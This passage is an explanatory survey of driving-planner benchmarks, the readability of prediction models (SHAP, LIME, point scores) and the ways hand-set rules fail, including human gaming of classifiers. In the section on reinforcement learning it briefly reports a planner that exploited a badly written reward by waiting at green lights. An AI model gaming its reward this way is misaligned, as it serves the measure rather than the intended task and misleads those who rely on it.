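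Each part of PDM-Closed's design contributes to its score. In traffic that follows IDM, the full planner scores 92 out of 100. It scores 89 without the sideways shifts, 88 without the range of speeds, and 86 without the forecast of other road users.

### Good imitators and good drivers

The table shows results on Val14, a set of 1,118 test scenes. The closed-loop scores are for IDM traffic.

| Planner | Type | Matching the human path | Driving in closed loop |
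|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-set | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-set | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 92 |

The team's poster, *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning*, gives slightly different figures (44 and 92 for PDM-Closed, 76 and 44 for Urban Driver) but shows the same pattern. Even plain IDM drove better than every purely learned planner in the comparison.

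PDM-Open, the best imitator, is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, so it cannot detect other cars. In one scene it correctly predicted the lane the human driver took, but once it was in control its errors built up and it drove off the road. IDM took a different lane from the human, which lowered its imitation score, but it drove safely. Imitation and driving also conflicted within IDM alone. When the team cut its maximum acceleration to a tenth, its imitation score rose from 38 to 48 but its driving score fell from 77 to 54.

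PDM-Hybrid gets high scores for both imitation and driving. PDM-Closed plans the path, and a small network adjusts only the positions more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller steers by the first two seconds of a plan, so the network improves the imitation score without affecting the driving. When the team let the network adjust the whole plan, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid beat 24 other teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged imitation and driving scores. Its driving scores in the challenge were close to its scores on Val14, which suggests that the team had not overfitted the hand-set numbers to its own test scenes.

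PDM-Closed scores 92, while replaying the human drivers' recordings in IDM traffic scores 80, but this doesn't mean that PDM-Closed drives better than people. The recordings probably score lower because a replayed car can't respond when the traffic around it departs from the recording.

### Learning by driving

A planner can also learn without imitation. In *reinforcement learning*, it drives in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, so its training includes the consequences of its own errors. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) used a reward based on the share of the route completed at each step. Speeding and other minor faults reduce the reward, and a collision ends the run.

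People still write the reward, and they can write it badly. With an older, more elaborate reward, the planner sometimes learned to wait at green lights because it received a steady reward for standing at red ones.

After 500 million training samples, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic, which reacts to the planner. The hand-set planner PDM-Closed scored higher, at 92.8 and 92.1, but took 104 milliseconds per decision, while CaRL took 14. Diffusion Planner, a strong planner trained by imitation, scored 89.6 in replayed traffic but only 82.7 in IDM traffic.

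In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner entirely by having it drive among copies of itself in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The planner drove 1.6 billion kilometres without seeing any human driving, and then scored 93.8 on nuPlan.

### Replacing the rule-driven traffic

IDM vehicles don't respond to cars in neighbouring lanes, so they interact poorly with a car that is changing lanes. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced them with SMART, a network trained on recorded traffic. Over eight seconds, SMART's vehicles ended up closer to the real ones, with an average error of 0.75 metres compared with 9.6 metres for IDM's. The study tested planners on Val14 and on Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes.

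| Planner | Val14: IDM traffic | Val14: SMART traffic | Hard set: IDM traffic | Hard set: SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| Urban Driver | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |

Nearly all scores fell, but the order at the top hardly changed. CaRL's one-point lead on Val14 is too small to be meaningful, because its score in IDM traffic differs by more than two points between this study and its own paper. Its eight-point lead on the hard set is more substantial, but the lead was nine points in IDM traffic, so learned traffic did not cause it. The hard set also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because the set's creators selected the scenes on which PDM-Closed had scored worst.

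Hagedorn and colleagues then tried 30 altered scenes in which the car has to change lanes, with ten scenes at each traffic density. These are the scores in SMART traffic:

| Planner | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 59 | 58 | 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| CaRL | 69 | 49 | 29 |
| PlanCNN | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 21 | 40 | 27 |

They conclude that all learned planners degrade abruptly beyond their limits, while rule-based ones maintain reasonable basic behaviour. CaRL and PlanCNN fit that description, but Diffusion Planner doesn't, because it performed poorly throughout and did worst in light traffic. Each column averages ten scenes, so one failed run can move an average by up to ten points.

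The rules also held up partly because they attempted less. In heavy traffic, a planner that stays in its lane usefully avoids a crash, but it may miss its turn and so fail the task. CaRL was also at a disadvantage because it had trained among IDM vehicles. In heavy IDM traffic it scored 66, more than twice its score with SMART.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used another learned traffic model and reached a different conclusion about imitators. With that model, Diffusion Planner's score on the hard set rose from 68.8 to 75.7, while PDM-Closed's fell from 75.2 to 67.3. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, 90.6 to 88.5.

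The likely reason is that traffic in nuPlan-R stays close to the recordings. Only the vehicles most involved with the planner's car follow the learned model, and the rest replay their recorded paths. *PlannerRFT*, which presents a newer learned planner, reports that in fully replayed traffic Diffusion Planner scores 76.0 on the hard set and PDM-Closed scores 65.1, almost the same as in nuPlan-R. Traffic like this suits a planner that learned from recordings. A planner's rank can therefore depend on which learned model drives the other cars.

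### Do purely learned planners now lead?

By 2026 the best purely learned planner had outscored PDM-Closed on Val14, but a combination of rules and learning scored higher than both. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) has PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner each propose a path, then chooses between them using hand-written checks and scores.

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
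|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Both | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given | 93.8 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-set | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| PlannerRFT | Learned | 90.0 | 84.5 |

PlannerRFT starts from an imitator and refines it by reinforcement learning in replayed traffic. There it beats PDM-Closed, the hand-set planner, by 77.2 to 65.1 on the hard set and narrowly on a random set. In IDM traffic, where other cars react, it trails PDM-Closed on all three sets. Planners that began as imitators still struggle in reactive traffic, whereas CaRL and GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving from the start, score at most slightly below PDM-Closed. Hagedorn and colleagues tested only public planners in SMART traffic, so their comparison leaves out GIGAFLOW, the strongest learned competitor, whose code is not public.

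### Does a rule-based benchmark favour rules?

PDM-Closed appears to have two advantages on nuPlan. The surrounding traffic follows the same formula that the planner uses to generate its candidate paths, and the planner's scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's.

Sharing a formula with the traffic explains little of PDM-Closed's success. The planner scores as well in replayed traffic as among IDM vehicles, and when the traffic on Val14 was switched to SMART, its score fell by four points, while the planners trained by imitation lost five on average. Sharing a formula can even cause collisions, because when an IDM planner drives among IDM vehicles, neither reacts to cars in the next lane.

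The scoring is a more serious concern, but learned planners can exploit it too. PlannerRFT's reward uses nuPlan's official weights, so it is trained directly on the measure later used to evaluate it. A better check is how well rules do without a copy of the score. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods, each with its own cost function for choosing paths. On Val14, the best scored 90.0 in replayed traffic and 90.4 in IDM traffic, two to three points below PDM-Closed. On the hard set with IDM traffic, it scored 79.3, four points above PDM-Closed.

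This weakens the objection but does not remove it. Look still tuned the planners' cost weights and safety margins to the official benchmark score, using random search on 84 nuPlan training scenes. Strictly speaking, the planners are therefore learned models with a few parameters.

Look's other test avoids that problem. Look ran the textbook planners, with no further tuning, in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. They replaced only the planner in UniAD, a learned system that turns camera images into driving plans, and received their view of the road from the rest of UniAD. The best of them scored 41.8, against 32.0 for UniAD's own planner. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of those the textbook planner completed the route with the same view of the road.

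However, picking the best of sixteen after the fact makes the result look better. The winner on nuPlan, which someone could have picked in advance, scored 34.9 on HUGSIM, only about three points more than UniAD's planner. Newer learned systems also do better than UniAD, and one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

The textbook planner gained most where another car was standing still or approaching predictably. It gained nothing when other cars steered towards it, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the turn.

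## What a readable rule gains in explanation and debugging

An engineer can trace a textbook planner's crash to a bad forecast because programmers wrote out every step between the forecast and the steering. Being able to read a predictor in this way can help with four different jobs:

- explaining one decision to the person it affects;
- predicting what the system will do in a new case;
- finding a fault;
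- repairing the fault without breaking something else.

A predictor can be good for one of these jobs and poor for another, so it helps to examine the same mistake across all of them.

### Tracing one wrong call

Suppose the online newspaper uses its point score, which gives a subscriber 3 points for having renewal off, 2 for being idle, and 1 each for a complaint and a discount. Staff call subscribers who reach 3 points. On day eight they call Dora, who says she reads the newspaper on her phone every morning.

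The newspaper accepts many false alarms to avoid a few misses, so it expects to call some people who mean to stay. But Dora was called because she got 2 points for being idle and 1 for her discount, and she isn't idle. The staff check the source of the idle cue and find that it counts only visits to the website, so everyone who reads in the phone app looks idle.

The fix is to count app visits as well, which takes 2 points off every app reader's score. This changes the decision only for those who have left renewal on and have complained, joined at a discount, or both. Those with renewal off still get a call, and those whose only sign was idleness never got one. Four yes-or-no cues have 16 combinations, so the staff can check all of them on paper. The staff could use the score to work out where to look, but they had to learn from Dora that the log was incomplete.

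Now suppose the newspaper had used gradient boosting, with 300 small trees fitted to last year's subscribers using 40 cues. The model gives Dora a 31% chance of cancelling, so she gets the same call. The staff can print the 300 numbers that add up to her score, but nobody could tell from them why she got it, so the staff need a summary. If the summary ranks idleness first, they will check the log and find the same gap. But the model may use six cues from that log, such as minutes read and days since the last visit, and if it splits the effect among them, none may stand out.

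The learned model is also harder to repair. Suppose last year's log shows 300 idle subscribers, 90 of whom cancelled, so the model learned a rate of 30%. But 100 of them were reading in the app, and only 10 of those cancelled. The other 200 were truly idle, and 80 of them, or 40%, cancelled. If the staff correct the log but keep the old model, it will still predict about 30% for people whose true rate is 40%. To retrain it, they need records of last year's app visits, which the newspaper may not have kept. Retraining refits all the trees, so predictions can change even for people who have never used the app. Forty yes-or-no cues have about a trillion combinations, so the staff can compare old and new decisions only on a sample.

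Part of this difficulty comes from fitting rather than opacity. A point score fitted to the same faulty log would be as easy to read as the editor's, but it would probably give idleness too few points, whereas the editor's 2 points did not depend on the log.

### What SHAP and LIME add

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is a common way to summarise how each cue contributed to a model's prediction. It takes the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one person, and divides it among the cues. Each cue's share is the average change in the prediction when that cue becomes known, taken over every order in which the cues could become known.

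Suppose only two cues matter for Dora and the average prediction is 20%. Knowing only that she is idle would give 26%, knowing only about her discount would give 21%, and knowing both gives 31%. The contributions, in percentage points, are

idle = ½ × (26 − 20) + ½ × (31 − 21) = 8,

discount = ½ × (21 − 20) + ½ × (31 − 26) = 3.

The SHAP values add up to the full gap of 11 points, which makes them easy to report. But the discount adds 1 point on its own and 5 points for someone idle, so its SHAP value of 3 matches neither case.

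LIME, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, makes many altered copies of Dora's record and collects the model's predictions for them. It then fits a small linear model to these predictions, giving the closest copies the most weight. The resulting explanation depends on which copies count as close. If the model predicts 31% for anyone with up to two visits and 15% for everyone else, copies with zero to two visits suggest that visits don't matter, while copies with zero to ten suggest that they matter a great deal.

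Such summaries can expose gross faults. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than the illness. Rudin, a prominent critic of explaining opaque models after the fact, accepts that even such an explanation would have revealed the problem.

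Summaries are less reliable when cues are related. To calculate a prediction for someone whose visits are "unknown", SHAP has to fill in values from other subscribers. If it draws each cue separately, it creates examples of people who never opened the newspaper but read it for 200 minutes, and the model's training data contained no such people. If it keeps the combinations realistic, it can credit a cue that the model ignores with the effect of a related cue that the model uses.

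Rudin gives a more serious example of the same confusion. Most models that predict new arrests use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the available data. A second model could use race to imitate their predictions quite well, but it would "explain" them by a factor that the original models never used. Rudin considers this the main flaw in ProPublica's analysis, which fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores.

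*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) likewise warns that SHAP and LIME may not reflect a model's actual reasoning. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, add that explanations can be unstable and open to manipulation. A SHAP summary gives the newspaper a good list of things to check, but it is a poor explanation to give Dora for her call.

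### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model rather than try to explain an opaque one. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Staff also have to debug both the model and the explanation.

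Long and secret scores cause practical trouble. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for three entries. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, though Rudin suspects that many don't know it. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that it is simple enough for people to read, but the company keeps it secret.

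These arguments would be weaker if readable models predicted much less accurately. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful cues, partly because of a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and cable accounts from the 1890s. When the data were held fixed, all the algorithms performed within 1% of one another. The larger gains came when power engineers read the simple models, noticed errors and helped to correct the data.

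Credit scoring is a second case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that Bruce Hoadley reported a similar result from the same company in 2001. His scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. The scorecard used about 30 characteristics, so it was readable on paper but too long to apply in one's head.

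In other studies, readable models performed worse than complex ones. The five-cue point scores of Jung and colleagues did somewhat worse than random forests. On hospital wards, eCART clearly beat NEWS, although nobody in that study tried a readable score fitted to the same data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets. Logistic regression came within 0.04 macro-F1 of boosted trees on three datasets but trailed by more than 0.4 on three others. A single decision tree was never more than 0.2 behind, so the choice of readable model mattered a great deal.

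*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives one reason for such gaps. A *generalised additive model* adds up a separate contribution from each cue. Each contribution can follow a curve, which a person can inspect on its own. The model loses accuracy where the effect of one cue depends strongly on several others.

Rudin proposes that governments ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least require sellers to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. The reporting requirement alone would have been informative for COMPAS, since a three-rule list predicts about as well.

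### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the *Rashomon set* as every model of a given type whose error on the data satisfies

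error ≤ lowest error + θ,

where θ is a tolerance such as 0.01. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

Noise makes this likelier because it shrinks the differences between models. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a short rule in 10%. Then chance events, such as a lost job or a lucky recovery, reverse a random share ρ of the outcomes. A model with error *e* now has an error of

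ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × *e*.

With ρ = 0.3, the two errors become 32% and 34%. The gap falls from 5 percentage points to 2, so the short rule belongs to the set at θ = 0.02. The gap is also harder to measure, because with 500 test cases the standard error of the complex model's error rate rises from 1.0 percentage point to 2.1.

Semenova and colleagues add that analysts respond to noise by restricting themselves to simpler models. Noise makes good training results carry over poorly to new cases, which analysts notice when they validate their models. Among simpler models, a larger share performs nearly as well as the best. The team found this larger share on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

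The argument doesn't apply where noise is low. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language for this reason. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that a simple explanation of an opaque model also sacrifices accuracy, even where a simple model of the real outcomes would not. This is because the opaque model's outputs contain no noise, since the same input always gives the same prediction.

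A rule can also belong to the Rashomon set and be useless. For the 1,000 invented subscribers, any model using only the two recorded cues makes at least 190 mistakes. Predicting that nobody will cancel makes 210, so that rule belongs to the set at θ = 0.02. To exclude it at that θ, the newspaper would have to define the set by the cost of mistakes instead of their number.

### Letting a computer choose the points

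Rounding a regression's weights is a quick way to look for a good short score, but it can lose useful information. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The "select, regress and round" method scales the weights first, which gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 if the maximum is set to 3. That keeps more information, but another maximum might be better, and the penalty that removed the weaker cues has already distorted the remaining weights.

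Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search for the whole-number points directly. Their program, RiskSLIM, minimises

(average logistic loss) + λ × (number of cues used),

where the logistic loss penalises confident wrong probabilities most and λ sets how much fit the author will give up to drop a cue. With 20 cues, of which exactly five get between −10 and 10 points, there are about 50 billion possible scores. RiskSLIM calculates the lowest loss that a whole group of scores could have and discards the group if that can't beat the best score so far. When no groups remain, it has proved that its score is the best possible on the training data. If that score predicts badly, the author knows that the limits on its size are to blame and not the search.

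FasterRisk skips this proof to save time and runs in minutes on a laptop. It builds a regression with few cues by adding one cue at a time while keeping several candidate models. It then looks for regressions that use other cues and fit nearly as well. Finally, it tries many scaling factors for each regression and rounds the weights one after another, so that later roundings can offset errors from earlier ones.

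The user gets a collection of scores to choose from. Liu and colleagues show two that estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant in patients who had a biopsy:

| Finding | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (clear) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
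| AUROC on test cases | 0.853 | 0.859 |

Scores A and B are practically equal in accuracy, but a 65-year-old with an oval lesion and a clear margin gets −4 points from A, which corresponds to a risk of 13.8%, and −1 point from B, which corresponds to 21.9%. A doctor can see that the difference comes from the lesion's shape and the extra point for age, and can judge which score is more sensible. The patient might reasonably ask why the hospital picked one over the other, and the chosen score doesn't contain that explanation.

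Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for models with few terms took significantly longer to train, and they call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax".

Newer methods do more than add points. In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) train a network whose units each take a few yes-or-no cues as input and switch on or off. A unit with four cues has only 16 possible inputs, so a program can list them all and convert the unit exactly into a short "and/or" rule. The prediction is a weighted sum of these rules and the original cues. The table compares the AUROC of TT-SPARSE with that of TabM, a strong opaque network, on six of the 28 datasets.

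| Task | TT-Sparse | Conditions in its rules | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| New arrest | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Credit-card default | 0.792 | 128 | 0.788 |
| Electricity price | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 |
| Forest type | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |
| Board-game endgames | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 |

The rules match the network on arrests and defaults, which depend heavily on unrecorded factors, but do much worse on endgames, where the position almost determines the result. This pattern fits the noise argument. Soegeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can't understand rule sets with more than about 50 conditions, and TT-Sparse's rule sets exceed that limit on most of the 28 datasets. The researchers work for a company that sells the method, and they did not compare it with pretrained tabular models.

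### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the claimed benefits in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used two or eight cues, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

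People who saw the two-cue model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-cue version, although they should have, since their own final estimates were on average worse than the model's. The eight-cue model with visible weights gave the worst results in the first two experiments.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it valued a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Most surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't.

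Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the experiment without this effect, participants had written down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the last experiment, the difference disappeared when a warning pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. Either remedy would be easy to add to the newspaper's screen, which could prompt callers for their own impression before it shows the score, or flag a subscriber who is "idle" but has just changed a password.

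The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its weights, so they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. Readability helped them because they were looking for a fault and had time to think, but it did not help participants who had to price one apartment after another. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and all four experiments used one kind of model and one task. A nurse who adds up NEWS scores every day might be better at noticing when a score is wrong.

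### When there are too many rules to read

Rule systems also become harder to understand as they grow. Each rule in XCON, the computer-configuration system, was readable on its own. A rule could apply when its conditions matched the current state of an order. If several rules matched, the system chose between them using general criteria, such as which was more specific, so a new rule could take precedence over an old one that the new rule's author had never seen. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs might interact, and if half of the rules changed every year, the maintainers were revising about 60 a week.

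Learned systems have a similar problem for a different reason. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". When engineers add a cue to a model or correct an old one, retraining shifts the weights of all the others. Thresholds set by hand for the old model may no longer suit the new one. Other teams may also be using the model's output without having told its owners. If the newspaper's finance department adds up the predicted cancellations to plan its budget, correcting the app log will change the budget too. A hand-set score can acquire hidden users in the same way, but its points change only when somebody edits them.

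In both kinds of system, engineers can keep a file of test cases with agreed answers and rerun them automatically after every change. The newspaper's file should include Dora, who reads in the app, has a discount and renewal turned on, and should not get a call. The file can cover all 16 combinations of cues for the four-cue score, but only the cases someone thought to include for XCON or a model with 300 trees.

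## How hand-set rules fail, and when to replace or combine them

A hand-set rule can pass every case in its test file and still predict badly, because the cases only check that the rule does what its author intended. The author may have missed a combination of cues, or customers may have changed since the rule was written. Most of these failures leave evidence in the records, so staff can check for them before deciding whether to repair the rule, replace it or add a model to it.

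### Cues that matter only together

Suppose an online shop sells in two countries. These are invented figures for 1,000 orders:

| Card | Delivery address | Orders | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 250 | 5 |
| Home | Abroad | 250 | 45 |
| Abroad | Home | 250 | 45 |
| Abroad | Abroad | 250 | 5 |

The fraud rate is 10% for both foreign and home cards, and 10% for both foreign and home addresses. Anyone who checked the cues one at a time would drop both. Together they are very useful, because the rate is 18% when the card and address countries differ and 2% when they match.

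A point score based on only these two cues cannot block the mismatched orders and accept the rest. Suppose a foreign card gets *a* points, a foreign address gets *b* points, and the score blocks any order with more than *t* points. Both *a* and *b* must exceed *t* to block both kinds of mismatch, and *t* must be at least 0 to accept orders with no foreign cue. Then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the score blocks the honest orders in the last row. Logistic regression has the same limit because it also adds up the cues. A fast-and-frugal tree fails too, because its first question must give the same final decision to all orders with foreign cards or to all orders with home cards.

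The shop can fix its rule by adding one cue, "card and address are from different countries". In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich recommends such combined cues as long as people can understand them. He warns that learning combinations of three or more cues takes massive amounts of data. Forty yes-or-no cues have 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, so someone who knows why a mismatch is suspicious can spare the shop a long search for the right combination.

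If nobody knows which combination to try, the shop can fit both a logistic regression and boosted trees to the same cues. Trees can combine cues, so clearly better predictions from them on new orders suggest that the rule is missing a combination.

### Pictures, sound and free text

A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and none of them alone counts for or against the presence of an object. A brighter pixel in one corner makes a cat neither more nor less likely, and a small movement of the camera changes nearly every value. Recognising the cat depends on combinations of values that nobody could write out. This is why learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors in Sutton's examples from vision and speech.

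Text is a less extreme case, because a single word can be a good cue. Yan's *The First Rule of Machine Learning* describes a Walmart rule that puts a product in the ring category if its title contains terms such as "ring" or "wedding band". A rule that matches the letters "ring" anywhere will also catch earrings, and one that matches only the whole word will still catch ring binders. Each exception needs another rule. When the list of exceptions keeps growing but the error rate hardly falls, hand-written rules have probably reached their limit.

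A simple cue attached to the raw input is still worth looking for. Yan quotes a practitioner whose models kept missing scammers' new websites. The scammers reused images without changing the filenames, so a list of filenames caught them without analysing the pictures. Another option is to use a learned model to extract cues from the picture and a hand-set rule to make the decision, as the textbook driving planners did with UniAD's perception output.

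### Thresholds that go stale

A threshold is set for particular costs and rates, and it can become wrong when these change. Suppose the online newspaper calls subscribers with 3 points or more because only 12% of those with 2 points cancel, and a call is worthwhile only if the chance of cancelling is above 20%. Then a price rise doubles everyone's odds of cancelling. For subscribers with 2 points, the odds rise from 0.12/0.88 = 0.136 to 0.273, which is a probability of 21%. They should now get a call, but the rule still excludes them.

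Costs can change too. If a call costs 20 euros instead of 10, calling a would-be canceller gains only 30 euros on average, and the threshold rises from 20% to 20/(20 + 30) = 40%.

AUROC would reveal neither change, because the score still ranks subscribers in much the same order. Staff need to check the cancellation rate at each score. If they expected 24 of 200 uncalled subscribers with 2 points to cancel and 43 do, the gap is about four standard errors and they need to review the threshold.

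A hand-set rule can fail because the data behind one of its cues is out of date or missing. Zinkevich reports that Google's app store once used a table that nobody had refreshed for six months, and that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. He also warns that a software change can cut the share of cases with a recorded value from 90% to 60%. A hand-set rule may treat a missing value as a "no" and raise fewer alarms without anyone noticing. Counting each week how often each cue is "yes" would catch this with almost no effort.

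Learned models go stale as well, sometimes faster. According to Zinkevich, most systems that choose advertisements need daily updates, and Google's app search could get worse within a month if its model isn't updated. But a program can retrain a model on a schedule, while a hand-set threshold stays the same until a person changes it.

### People who game a known rule

Suppose the newspaper's callers can offer a free month. Of the 100 subscribers who have already switched off renewal, 60 are going to cancel. Then readers hear that switching off renewal leads to a call, and 150 loyal readers switch it off. The cancellation rate among people with renewal off falls from 60% to 60/250, or 24%, and most of the free months go to people who would have stayed.

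*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the gaming of a classifier as a contest between two players. "Jury" chooses the classifier, and "Contestant" then changes his own data to get a better result, taking into account the cost of the change. The paper links the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) explicitly states the assumption that people don't game a rule when the cost outweighs the benefit. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the theory also usually assumes people know the classifier exactly. That assumption fits a published, readable rule much better than a secret model.

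A rule's author can sometimes allow for gaming in advance. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants with a true score of at least 60. A loan is worth 50 euros to an applicant, and raising the score by one point costs 5 euros. Anyone with a true score of at least 50 can then reach 60 for no more than the loan is worth. If the lender moves the threshold to 70, only people with a true score of at least 60 can do so. The loans then go to the applicants the lender wanted to approve, but honest applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 have to pay for points they should not need. The correction fails if some applicants can buy a point for 2.50 euros, because they can get from 50 to 70 for 50 euros.

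*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment in Kenya that tested how people game an algorithm. The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high-income. The researchers had measured how hard each behaviour was to change by paying people to change it. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, as were simple quantities, such as average call length, compared with complex ones, such as the variation in call length.

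Their method uses these costs when it sets the weights. With a single cue, suppose a person gains *w* for each unit of the cue and pays (*c*/2) × *d*² to change it by *d* units. The most profitable change is

*d* = *w* / *c*,

so people change a cue most when it has a large weight and is cheap to fake. If *c* were the same for everyone, all would move by the same amount and their ranking would not change. The damage comes from differences in *c*, because a high value may then mean only that someone finds faking easy.

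When participants knew the rule, standard models performed 23% worse on average. With models that anticipated gaming, disclosure reduced performance by about 8%. So a decision-maker can publish a rule with a moderate loss of performance if its cues are hard to fake. Short rules are at a disadvantage here because they tend to rely on simple behaviours. The stakes in the experiment were also small. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Colombia in which local officials learned the eligibility rule for a public programme, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

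Gaming often shows up as a cluster of cases just past the threshold, or as a cue that becomes more common while its link to the outcome weakens. Many companies respond by keeping the rule secret and retraining often. In the Kenya team's simulations, retraining could perform poorly and sometimes never stabilised. Zinkevich advises engineers to use one system to rank content posted in good faith and another to filter spam, using obvious hand-set rules and models that they update at least daily.

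### Coarse rules and disadvantaged groups

A short rule gives the same result to people who differ only in facts it leaves out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that this can harm a disadvantaged group. One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. In the invented figures below, merit depends only on grades and essays, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group, D, have the best combinations of the two.

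| Grades | Essay | Merit | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Good | Weak | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| Poor | Strong | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Poor | Weak | 30 | 10 | 55 |

The college has 50 places and draws lots among the 95 applicants with good grades. Their average merit is 80.5, and about 13 of the 50 admitted students come from D.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that for every simple rule, some more complex rule does better on both merit and D's share. Ten applicants from D have good grades and strong essays. Their merit of 90 is above their pool's average, so the college can admit them first and draw lots for the other 40 places. Average merit rises to 81.5, and about 17 students now come from D. The general proof is to find a pool that contains members of D above its average or members of A below it, and separate them from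 the rest.

The second theorem is about using group membership. Among applicants with good grades, those from A have an average merit of 81.4 and those from D have 78. A college that ignores essays and cares only about merit would therefore give all 50 places to applicants from A. If it read the essays, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its estimate of their merit.

A field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, fits this pattern. Racial gaps in callbacks to job applicants grew after some American localities barred employers from asking about criminal records.

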